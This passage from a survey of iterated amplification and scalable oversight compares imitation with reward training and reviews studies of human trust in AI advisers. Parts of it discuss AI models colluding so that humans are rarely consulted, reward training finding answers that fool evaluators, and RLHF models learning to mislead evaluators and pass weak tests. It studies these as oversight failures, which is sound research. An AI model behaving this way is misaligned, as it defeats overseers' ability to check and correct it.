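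Predictions become less reliable where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A language model making yes-or-no judgements was right 93% of the time on those items, but about 76% of the time when no label had a majority.

Predicting a particular person is much harder. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models received people's answers to more than 500 questions and then predicted the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The correlation between predicted and actual answers averaged only 0.20. A well-known earlier result looks far better, with models built from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people reproducing their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

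Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* how a high score like this can mislead. Most people's answers to a survey question lie fairly close to the average, so a model can score well without any information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average answer to each question. Across four datasets, the models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the remaining variation. Guessing the average for everyone was more accurate than the models in all four.

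When people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the remaining variation persisted, so most of it was not noise. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander, and the model captured about a tenth of this question-specific part. Training on human answers made the spread of predictions in one dataset look much more like the spread of human answers, but the trained model captured less about individuals than before in both datasets where the researchers could compare.

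An H' that predicts the average person behaves much like a majority vote. It leaves out the night buses if only one planner in five thinks of them. A developer who chose a planner for her unusual prudence could end up with an H' that behaves like an ordinary planner.

Results from the newest models are only a little more encouraging. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a person's record and asked for the missing answers in 29 domains, most of them questionnaires. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 39% to 42% right. Chiron, a smaller model trained for this task, got 50%, though only 39% in four domains left out of its prediction training. The researchers compared Chiron only with other language models, not with the average answer, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from using the individual's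 record. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), people working from long records of others' behaviour predicted it substantially better than the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, so the models were missing something that the records contained.

Chiron's predictions are all choices from fixed options, whereas H' has to write text. The closest evidence on free text comes from models that simulate people talking to an AI assistant. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested such simulators by giving each one a task. Only 10% of GPT-5.6-Sol's conversations passed as human with at least one of three automatic detectors, compared with 72% for UserLM-2.0, the researchers' own simulator. But only 46% of UserLM-2.0's conversations sounded natural, covered at least 80% of the task and ended properly, compared with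 80% of real conversations. On tasks with seven parts, the figures were 13% for UserLM-2.0 and 82% for people.

Real users gave 56% of the details of their task in the first message, while two ordinary assistant models playing the user gave 70% to 77%. If H' similarly asks fuller and tidier questions than planners do, X will practise on questions that are easier to understand than the ones it will get from people. Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 with a single assistant, and they list robustness to other assistants as future work. H' needs that robustness from the start because X keeps changing.

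The researchers first rewarded the simulator for fooling a fixed detector. Within 75 training steps, it was doing so by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns, which made it sound less human. They had to retrain the detector every 25 steps on new simulated conversations alongside real ones. A developer who tuned H' against a fixed test of whether it resembles a person could expect similar trouble.

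### When the model consults itself

Evan Hubinger expects the human to drop out of iterated amplification fairly quickly. He thinks people are mostly useful at the beginning, before the model has learned to split questions properly. After that, the model can take H's place and consult copies of itself. Christiano and colleagues had also suggested that a very capable X might take over finding useful subquestions, but they held that a human must be involved because the method has no external objective.

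In his 2020 overview, Hubinger describes a gradual version in which the model plays H for a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident. He considers the resulting procedure effectively the same. A rough calculation shows when that is plausible. Suppose each round of training moves 0.1% of the model's decisions away from what a person would decide, and none of these changes cancel out. If people make a random tenth of the decisions and the model learns from them, so that a tenth of the accumulated drift disappears each round, the total settles at about 0.9%. If they make one decision in a hundred, it settles at about 10%, and if they make none, it keeps growing.

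Consulting people where the model is least confident uses their time more efficiently. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, Hubinger adds a second model that predicts how good the first model's answers are. The training software assigns people the subquestion whose answer is predicted to be worst, and uses the first model in place of a person when its answer is predicted to be good enough. Hubinger acknowledges a serious danger that the two models, if they had goals of their own, could cooperate so that a person was almost never consulted on some particular question.

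The scheme could fail even without such cooperation, because a model can be confident and wrong. Nakamura and colleagues found that their models disagreed about three times as much on texts the students disagreed about as on texts they agreed about. If a model's confidence follows the same pattern, people will mostly see cases where another person might well have answered differently, and seldom see cases where people would agree and the model is confidently wrong. Having people check a random sample of the confident decisions would catch some of these mistakes, but it would take up some of the human time the scheme was meant to save.

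If people stop taking part altogether, they influence training only through what the model has already learned from them. For permutations, that could be enough. The lookups and the halving rule together determine every answer, so a model that followed them exactly could train alone without introducing errors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues more generally that if people always split a question into strictly smaller ones, the process should in theory have only one fixed point, meaning one set of answers that further rounds would not change. Those answers could still be bad, since a rule that leaves out night passengers also has a single fixed point.

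The argument also assumes that the rule stays the same, but in practice the rule is whatever H' has learned. A developer could freeze H' when the people leave. This would preserve their decisions, but H' would be unprepared for replies that X had not yet learned to give. If H' keeps learning from the composite's own work, it can adapt to those replies, but the developer then can't tell an improvement in how it splits questions from a gradual change in what it counts as a good transit system.

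## Copying what people do, or rewarding what they approve of

The developer also has to decide how X should learn from the composite, whoever plays H. X can copy the composite's answers, or it can give its own answers and learn to get high scores from the composite. Christiano and colleagues used copying in 2018, and OpenAI presented the method as a way to avoid writing a reward function. Christiano and Ought later moved towards reward, while Hubinger preferred copying.

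### Two updates from one transit question

*A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes both options as variants of the same loop. In imitative amplification, the next version of X learns to imitate the composite. In approval-based amplification, it trains on the composite's approval signal.

Suppose X can give three answers to the transit question and currently gives them with the probabilities in the table below. The composite works through its subquestions and chooses the first design because of the night workers. If X learns by copying, that answer becomes more likely and the other two less likely.

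If X learns from reward, it gives an answer and the composite then scores it. Suppose X recommends the first design because of its passenger count and scores 0.6 out of 1. The night-worker answer would have scored 0.9 and the cost answer 0.2, so X's average score, weighted by how likely it is to give each answer, is 0.39. Since 0.6 is above average, X becomes more likely to give the passenger-count answer again.

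| X's answer | Before | After copying | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, because night workers need it | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| First design, because it carries more people | 30% | 28% | 36% |
| Second design, because it costs less per passenger | 60% | 41% | 54% |

These figures come from a standard update with a large step. X has a weight for each answer and gives that answer with probability proportional to e raised to the weight. Copying raises the weight of the composite's answer by 1 − p, where p is that answer's current probability, and lowers the weight of each other answer by its own probability. The reward update makes the same change in favour of the answer X gave, multiplied by the gap between that answer's score and the average, here 0.21.

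Copying shows X the composite's answer immediately, whereas reward training can find it only if X happens to try it. A fourth possible answer recommends the first design on the false but persuasive grounds that it will double incomes along the route. The composite would score this answer 0.95 but never gives it, so copying makes X less likely to give it. Reward training will eventually favour it over the other three if X tries it often enough.

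### The robot that copies only failures

A perfect copy never does anything the original would not do, so it is easy to see why perfect copying rules out most catastrophes. Christiano grants this in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, but argues that an imperfect copy offers no such guarantee.

In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If it always fails, it matches the person in 5% of trials, whereas if it always stacks the blocks slowly, it never does, so by this measure the robot copies the person best by failing every time.

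More sophisticated measures can give the same result. One is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, if the robot always fails. It is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does.

Something similar could happen with the transit question. H and ten copies of X may together produce a careful comparison that X cannot reproduce in one step. If this composite occasionally runs out of steps and replies that the designs are about equally good, X can copy that reply perfectly. A rough comparison that picks the right design would be more useful than the evasive reply, but X cannot learn this from the composite's records because they contain no rough comparisons. A language model would probably not fail this completely, but it might copy the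 style of the careful comparison and lose the reasoning.

This was one of the reasons Ought gave for switching to factored evaluation in 2019, along with practical reasons such as the size of its trees. A demonstration shows the intended behaviour, but a system that can't match it exactly also needs a measure of how far any other answer falls short. Factored evaluation provides a reward function that ranks the answers the system can give. Ought expected finished systems to combine generation and evaluation, or to use something else.

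According to Wei Dai, Christiano thought that copying would have serious problems once the composite became more capable than any model of X's kind could be. Dai suggested the composite could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. It could raise the difficulty until X stopped learning, then back off and try another approach.

Christiano had proposed a related idea in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, because he expected AI systems to be very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others. A second model learns to tell H's behaviour from X's, and H uses that model's output to act more like X. The person with the blocks would learn to stack them slowly. Christiano was unsure this could work, because finding a way to do a task within X's limits may be much harder than doing it without them.

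Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend copying in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. But in amplification, X imitates a composite that contains copies of X, so their defence applies only to the extent that the composite behaves like the people in it.

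### What reward training looks for

An evaluator's rare mistakes matter much more when a system searches for high scores. Suppose one possible answer in a thousand would fool a planner into giving it a higher score than any honest answer. A composite that answers without regard to its score will seldom produce one of these. But if X tries 5,000 answers at random and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 99% chance of keeping one that fools her, even though she is just as reliable as before. Real training also favours answers that score highly, though it does not search this way, and people sometimes approve wrong answers from AI systems they supervise.

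X does not have to intend to deceive anyone. Dai pointed out that X might be reasoning about something unrelated, such as bus timetables, when it happens to produce an answer that exploits a flaw in the planner's judgement. Training then reinforces that reasoning because it led to a high score. A planner who inspected the reasoning for signs of deception would find none.

The evaluator may also lack information that X has about how it arrived at an answer. Christiano's example is an AI system that is supposed to draw an original picture but makes a modified copy of an existing one. Detecting this may require comparing the drawing with every existing picture, although the system needed only one to make the copy. Similarly, a passenger forecast could be another city's forecast with the names changed. Christiano suggested giving the evaluator access to how X produced its answer, or training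 X to explain it. But an honest explanation will sometimes lower X's score, so training X to score well can conflict with training it to explain its answers honestly.

### Dai and Hubinger

Hubinger thought the composite could watch for such flaws by inspecting each new version of X during training. If something went wrong, the developer could return to the last sound version and retrain from there. He assumed that training would change X slowly and continuously, so that an earlier version's composite could always oversee the current version.

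Dai was not persuaded, because training might have far more computing power than X and eventually find every flaw in the evaluator. He argued that X and the composite would both be weak in the early rounds, so even a moderately clever training process could outdo them. Future training methods might also make sudden jumps, as people do when they see where a series of improvements is heading. Hubinger said he would be surprised by such jumps. For the early rounds, he relied on people having good enough tools to understand simple models without help. He conceded that it was still a very open question what the composite should look for and how it could be sure of finding it.

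It turned out that they had been discussing different systems. In Hubinger's version, X learned its answers by copying, and the inspection was a separate training signal that rewarded X for being transparent. Dai had assumed that Christiano and Ought meant to use reward for the answers as well, and he was much more optimistic about Hubinger's version because X could game only the inspection. Hubinger mostly agreed, and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up copying. But Hubinger still thought that inspection could help a system trained by reward, since it might show whether X was tricking the evaluator.

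Hubinger's main argument for copying is that, if training worked perfectly, it would produce HCH, a tree of people, and researchers can at least reason about people and how they interact. Perfect approval training would instead produce a tree in which people alternate with models that search for whatever will win approval. He considered having the planner write her own answer first and then score X's by how close it was to hers, but seeing X's answer could change her idea of what counts as close.

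This is a good reason to prefer copying if X can copy well. It does not address the problem of the blocks, which arises because X cannot copy well. A developer who knows what perfect training would produce still does not know what X will do when it falls short.

Saunders also doubted that the two methods were as different as Hubinger thought. His *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019) describes the goal of reward training as finding the answer that an amplified overseer would approve of most. A person in HCH could ask for that answer too, and a faithful copy of the tree would then run the same dangerous search. Instructions could forbid such requests, but then the tree might be unable to solve many hard problems.

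Dai similarly argued that a claim that HCH is safe means little without some account of what it can do, since HCH is trivially safe if the people in it answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted this, but thought a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be too weak than unsafe. Saunders wanted to use copying as much as possible and to use reward only where copying failed. That seems the most sensible of these positions, though a developer would still have to recognise where copying fails.

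### Christiano's case for reward

Dai asked Christiano why he wanted to use reward at all. Developers usually choose it because nobody can demonstrate the task, because judging takes less effort than demonstrating, or because they want a system that outperforms its demonstrators. None of these reasons seemed to apply, because the composite could already demonstrate the performance X was meant to reach.

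Christiano answered that a safe method has to be competitive with other ways of building AI. He did not see how copying people could be competitive unless reward added nothing. His argument depends on a prediction about machine learning, and neither of them had an experiment comparing the two methods inside the full loop.

He described several difficulties in turning human judgement into a reward, though he considered them relatively straightforward. For example, a planner cannot wait forty years to see how a transit system turns out, so her score has to include a prediction of its long-term effects. Her scores will also be inconsistent, so he suggested that she compare two answers instead of scoring each separately. If she is unsure about population growth, her estimate of each design's benefits could be wrong by €200 million, which would hide a real difference of €20 million. In a direct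 comparison, much of that error affects both designs equally and cancels out.

Uncertainty about what she values is harder to handle. Christiano suggested measuring every preference against a fixed yardstick, such as money, but the choice of yardstick can change the decision. Suppose X estimates a 99% chance that the planner would pay €10 million to get the first design instead of the second, and a 1% chance that she cares very little about money and would pay €5 billion to get the second. Weighted by probability, the first possibility adds €9.9 million in favour of the first design, and the other adds €50 million in favour of the second. X would choose the second design, despite estimating a 99% chance that she prefers the first. Christiano therefore recommended a yardstick whose value stays fairly stable, such as a mixture of the user's time and income.

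Another problem is that a composite takes much longer to score an answer than X takes to give one. If scoring takes ten times as long, the developer has time to score fewer than one answer in ten, and X has to learn from the others without a score. Christiano hoped that training methods could handle having so few scores.

He also thought demonstrations could help X get started. Almost every possible string of text is a terrible answer, so a system that starts from nothing may never find an answer worth rewarding. A demonstration can serve as a hint, while X is still trained to maximize the reward.

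Christiano expected most of the work to go into harder problems, including answers that exploit flaws in the reward. His main hope was that the evaluator could be smarter than X and have some access to how X reached its answer. The composite is supposed to provide the smarter evaluator.

### Teaching a model to summarise books

The experiment with human participants that comes closest to iterated amplification used demonstrations first, then rewards. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Jeff Wu, Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels.

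A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries, and usually needed two more levels. At every level, the model also received as many earlier summaries as would fit, to give it some of the story so far.

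Paid labellers trained by the researchers wrote example summaries, and the model learned to copy these summaries. Labellers then compared two of the model's summaries of the same text and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices by giving each summary a score. The difference between two scores determined the predicted chance that a labeller would prefer one summary to the other. For example, a summary that scored 1 point higher had a 73% chance of being preferred. The researchers then trained the summarising model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started from.

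The researchers began with the task of summarising the passages that feed into a book's first second-level summary. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the task of combining them, and later they used tasks from every level. They judged by eye when to move on. Starting at a higher level would have wasted the labellers' time, because they would have had to work from an untrained model's nonsensical summaries. An untrained X causes the same difficulty in iterated amplification.

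Splitting the books saved a lot of human effort. Labellers took more than 12 hours to read a full book and another hour to write a summary, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. The researchers estimated that labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 full books in the time spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons.

They also compared copying with reward, using a smaller model and only the opening passages. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations, but training on 10,000 of each worked significantly better than training on 20,000 demonstrations. A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 1.8, so the mixed set of 20,000 took roughly 1,400 hours of human time, compared with 2,200 for demonstrations alone.

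This supports Christiano's view that demonstrations are a good start and that reward can then add something. It does not test the main objection to reward, because the labellers could read the whole passage and had a fair chance of noticing a bad summary. Even so, when the researchers started each round of reward training from the previous reward-trained model, the model tended to begin summaries with a character's name and the word "reflects", so they went back to starting each round from the latest model trained by copying.

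### How good the summaries were

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best large model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

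Labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was right about 89% of the time. But the agreement rate doesn't measure how often they made the same mistake.

Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries at any single level, because errors built up from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand for a dance. The passage alone does not make that clear, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller at the next level saw only the summaries, and so would have judged a summary that repeated this mistake to be accurate. The model also confused characters and left out central facts. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

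The errors also weakened the training signal. Labellers agreed less often when they worked from less coherent summaries, so feedback was poorest near the top of the tree. Training on every level worked no better than training on the opening section alone, and the last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. This is discouraging for iterated amplification, which depends on people giving useful feedback on work that a model has already processed. But a model trained only on opening sections could summarise entire books quite well, and more training on the lowest level usually improved the summaries one level up.

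Labellers might have caught some of the errors if they had judged each summary against the original text, using the lower summaries only as an aid. Someone who checked the passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in its context would have seen that the man wanted a dance. The researchers would have preferred this rule, but they left it for later work because their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time and the task would have become harder for labellers.

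### Who chose the pieces

The largest difference from iterated amplification is that a program, not a person, split each book.

| | Iterated amplification | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | H, who picks each subquestion after seeing earlier replies | A program, which cuts the text by length |
| Where training starts | Questions from the whole tree | The smallest pieces |
| What stands in for people | H', which predicts H's subquestions and answers | A reward model, which predicts labellers' preferences |
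| What the finished system does | Answers in one step | Works through the whole tree again |

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people can find useful subquestions. A small side test suggests that the choice of subquestions matters. The researchers added a reader's question to the instructions at every level, so that the model could keep whatever was relevant. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could then be answered correctly from the final text, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries.

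Better splitting might not be enough. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which resentment builds through details scattered across many chapters. Each detail is too minor to appear in a chapter summary, but together they form a major theme.

### Recursive reward modelling and process supervision

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent to maximise it. In the recursive version, agents trained on easier tasks help the user judge harder ones. For example, a transit planner might train one assistant to check passenger forecasts and another to check costs, then use both when she scores a complete plan. Christiano regards this as a form of iterated amplification. The book experiment also fits the description if the lower summaries are meant to help labellers judge the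 higher ones.

Process supervision rewards each step of reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the result. For a transit plan, an evaluator would score the forecast, the cost estimate and the comparison separately. X then gets less credit for a good conclusion reached by bad reasoning. The book experiment worked somewhat like this, since each summary got its own reward and the final summary's score had no effect on the lower ones. But scoring the steps helps only if evaluators can recognise a bad one, and in an obfuscated argument every step looks sound.

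### Training signals without people

Nobody seems to have published a run of the complete loop with people as H, although a developer may have tried it privately or under another name. Recent projects with similar methods or vocabulary get their training signal from other sources.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes its training as "Distillation and Amplification", but the teacher is a stronger model from DeepSeek. The teacher supplied five million examples of multi-step tasks, and a teacher's critiques helped the smaller model learn to correct its errors. Iterated amplification is meant for cases where no stronger teacher exists.

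*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write subquestions, which is closer to H's job. A second model uses the subquestions in several attempts at the original question, and the first model is rewarded when they lead to correct answers. This tests directly whether a split is useful, and does so more cleanly than any human experiment described so far, but it works only on questions with known answers.

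*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) removes the teacher as well. A model wrote small programs for transforming text, an exact interpreter checked them, and the model trained on its own verified output. It improved from round to round, but the gains did not accelerate. With enough attempts per problem, the original model overtook the trained one in every run, so training had mostly made existing abilities easier to reach. Iterated amplification needs more, because each round is supposed to make new questions answerable. It can also use H's ability to combine the work of several copies, which this experiment lacked.

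These projects show that a developer can sometimes do without human labels, but not how much of the feedback used to train today's leading models still comes from people. Two of the projects replace human judgement with a known answer or an exact check, and the transit question has neither. A language model could score the two designs instead, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust its scores.

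## People who trust the assistant they are supervising

In iterated amplification, trust matters even before anyone scores a finished plan, because H relies on replies from X, the system H is training. If H believes a wrong reply, the mistake enters the data X learns from next.

### How X's mistakes come back as training data

Suppose H is comparing the two transit designs and asks whether the first design's extra passengers could get to work some other way. Most of them work night shifts and could not. A copy of X replies that most of them own cars, and mentions a household survey. The error then spreads in five steps:

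1. The reply is plausible, so H accepts it without asking to see the survey.
2. H decides that the extra passengers hardly matter and recommends the second design, which is cheaper.
3. The software stores this recommendation as the composite's answer, and X trains on it.
4. H' trains on the whole record and learns that a planner who gets such a reply finishes without checking it.
5. When H next asks about a similar pair of designs, X's reply already reflects the mistake, and H may take it for independent confirmation.

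Training can still correct the original error, because the software sometimes draws the question about cars as a separate practice question. If the composite then looked up the survey, it would give X the right answer. But H' has just learned not to look up the survey, which makes this correction less likely.

The scripted H of 2018 also left some of X's replies unchecked, but it made the lookups its rules required throughout training, however fluent the replies were. A human planner sees X's replies improve from nonsense to competent prose, so she has good reason to check less as training goes on, but the remaining errors also become harder to see.

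A rough calculation shows how much checking the method needs. Suppose X gets 10% of questions wrong at every level, and each of the composite's answers depends on three replies from X. If H catches and corrects nine in ten of the wrong replies, about 3% of the composite's answers are wrong, so X can learn from them. If H catches only half, about 14% are wrong, and X would do better to keep its own answers. H has to catch about two-thirds of the wrong replies for the composite to be as accurate as X alone. This threshold is lower if subquestions are easier than the questions they serve, and higher if H also rejects some correct replies.

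### Two kinds of bias

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments on whether people catch such errors. The researchers distinguish automation bias from confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from.

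A planner with no opinion about car ownership who accepts X's claim because it came from X shows automation bias. If she already prefers the second design and searches X's reply for sentences that support it, as she would with a colleague's memo, she shows confirmation bias. Both biases can affect the same planner when she adopts a belief from X and then favours evidence that supports it.

Trusting a machine can be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about a question, and has a source that is right 75% of the time, should give its answer a probability of 75%. Trust becomes a bias when contrary evidence fails to lower it, or when irrelevant evidence raises it.

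### Questioning a model that is usually right

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, because few participants would know much about these topics. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the language model GPT-3.5, and then gave new probabilities. They spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand, and gave each person three that it had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

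Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. That was a large improvement, but participants would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

People could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. They became more confident in the model's original answer even when it was wrong, but less so than when it was right. The researchers measured this shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds people gave the answer. The average shift was 1.51 when the model had been right and 0.80 when it had been wrong, which would move someone who began at 50% to 82% or 69% respectively.

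Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. They moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 on average, against 1.60 for the others. Their final accuracy was 73% against 69%, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. But the model was usually right, and doubting it more made their stated probabilities worse overall. Their Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and truth, where lower is better) was 0.376, against 0.329 for the others.

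Each participant faced one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. The researchers read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In another 12, the participant had made a lucky mistake, learned nothing useful or relied on outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or worked out the answer from information in them. These 40 were about one in five of all participants, and many of them would have had no contradiction to find if the model had been consistently wrong.

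Recchia and colleagues also tried something close to the job of H'. They gave GPT-3.5 a transcript of each participant's questioning and told it to imitate the person's strategy on 72 new questions, where its usual accuracy was 75%. Half the participants knew that they would earn £6 if this raised the score by ten percentage points, but nobody earned it. The model's best score with any transcript was 84.9%, apparently because that transcript's great length led it to reconsider its first answer, an effect that has little to do with good supervision.

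### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second study gave people more time and let them search the web, because seven minutes with no outside sources is a hard test. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using any AI system, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

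The list of suggested questions did not help, as people who had it averaged 73% and people who did not averaged 74%. In the first of two groups of recruits, those with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance). Outside experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert somewhere useful. This is discouraging for amplification, where a capable X might eventually suggest the subquestions that H should ask about X's work.

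The more troubling finding is that people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the web research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants took any confirmed detail as evidence for the whole answer. In the transit case, a planner might confirm that the household survey exists and covers the right district, and become more confident that the night workers own cars, although she has not checked that.

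Another possible explanation is that the web misleads people on the same questions that mislead GPT-4, whether or not they have seen an AI's answer. Ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. The researchers recruited this small group separately, so the average proves little, but the scores varied more widely than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for those who had seen the answers. The ten scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them were higher than any of the 106.

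We would expect this if an AI's answer pulls everyone towards the AI's own accuracy, helping the weakest researchers and hurting the strongest. A developer who hired an unusually careful planner as H would then lose much of the benefit of her care. A vote among several planners wouldn't restore it, because they would all have read the same reply.

### An earlier success, explained differently

These results were less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 experiment, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model outscored both unaided people and the model alone. Bowman's team thought that careful questioning had contributed. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and doubted this, at least for the factual questions. Participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended with a wrong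 one (5.6). The gap was wider in a replication (3.6 against 5.8).

They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. The data fit this, but conversations may have been longer because the questions were harder, so the figures do not show that questioning a model does harm. The pattern also did not appear in the reading-comprehension half of the experiment, where people with the model also did better than the model alone.

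If the suggestion is right, the advantage will shrink as models improve. Suppose someone knows 20 answers out of 100 and copies a model for the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, the person will score 80, five points more than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person will score 96, only one point more. In amplification, H would then have to add something other than facts, such as a better way of combining the work of several copies of X.

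### Debate about COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question both. In "consultancy" sessions, a single copy argued one side. The copies could cite reference sources in both kinds of session.

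Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, to 60.0%. The drop came from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56%. Sceptical judges improved under both methods, with no significant difference between the two.

The consultancy sessions also show how people respond when an AI contradicts them. Judges who were wrong ended up with the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, while judges who were right gave up their answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the falsehood. People were more open to good arguments than to bad ones, but a single confident adviser still talked them out of a correct belief about half the time. This looks more like excessive trust in the adviser than confirmation bias, which would have led judges to keep their correct answers.

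The two teams measured success against different baselines, so the comparison is too indirect to show that debate works and that Recchia and colleagues chose weak remedies.

| | Recchia and colleagues, first study | Recchia and colleagues, second study | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the AI's side | The model | The model | The researchers, at random |
| Score from always agreeing with a single AI | 75% | 75% | About 50% |
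| Final accuracy with a single AI | 69% | 74% | 60% |
| Final accuracy with the extra help | 73% (both arguments) | 73% (research list) | 70% (debate) |

Rahman and colleagues told the consultant which side to take, so it was right only about half the time and deferring to it was a poor strategy. They did not test whether debate beats an adviser that gives its own best answer. X in amplification is that kind of adviser, and if training works, it is right more often as it learns.

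The help also differed. The GPT-4o debaters answered each other's points over three rounds, whereas participants in the first Recchia study read one fixed argument for each answer and then talked to a single model. The judges of COVID-19 claims also had opinions to defend, which is unlikely with a topic like Lojban. Both experiments nevertheless suggest that seeing the opposing case helps people most when the AI's answer is wrong.

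### Answers that become more convincing without becoming more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained for human approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems. The reward came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement, not from the people who judged the models in the experiments. For programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests.

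Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs and still made more mistakes.

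*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) has since challenged the experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models were given no story. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to be right, so it can only learn to write persuasively. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading trend disappeared. However, they tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judgements. They also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

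Their criticism greatly weakens the 2024 result as evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give a model the information it needs. It weakens the result less as evidence about amplification, where the judge often sees only part of the material by design. H may have to assess a claim about page 83 without having read that page.

If X learns by copying the composite, it gets no reward for persuading anyone. But H's checks still filter what X learns from, so the errors H misses will tend to be plausible ones. Manipulation would be a harder problem, but this one arises even if no part of the system is trying to manipulate H.

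### People who oversee coding agents

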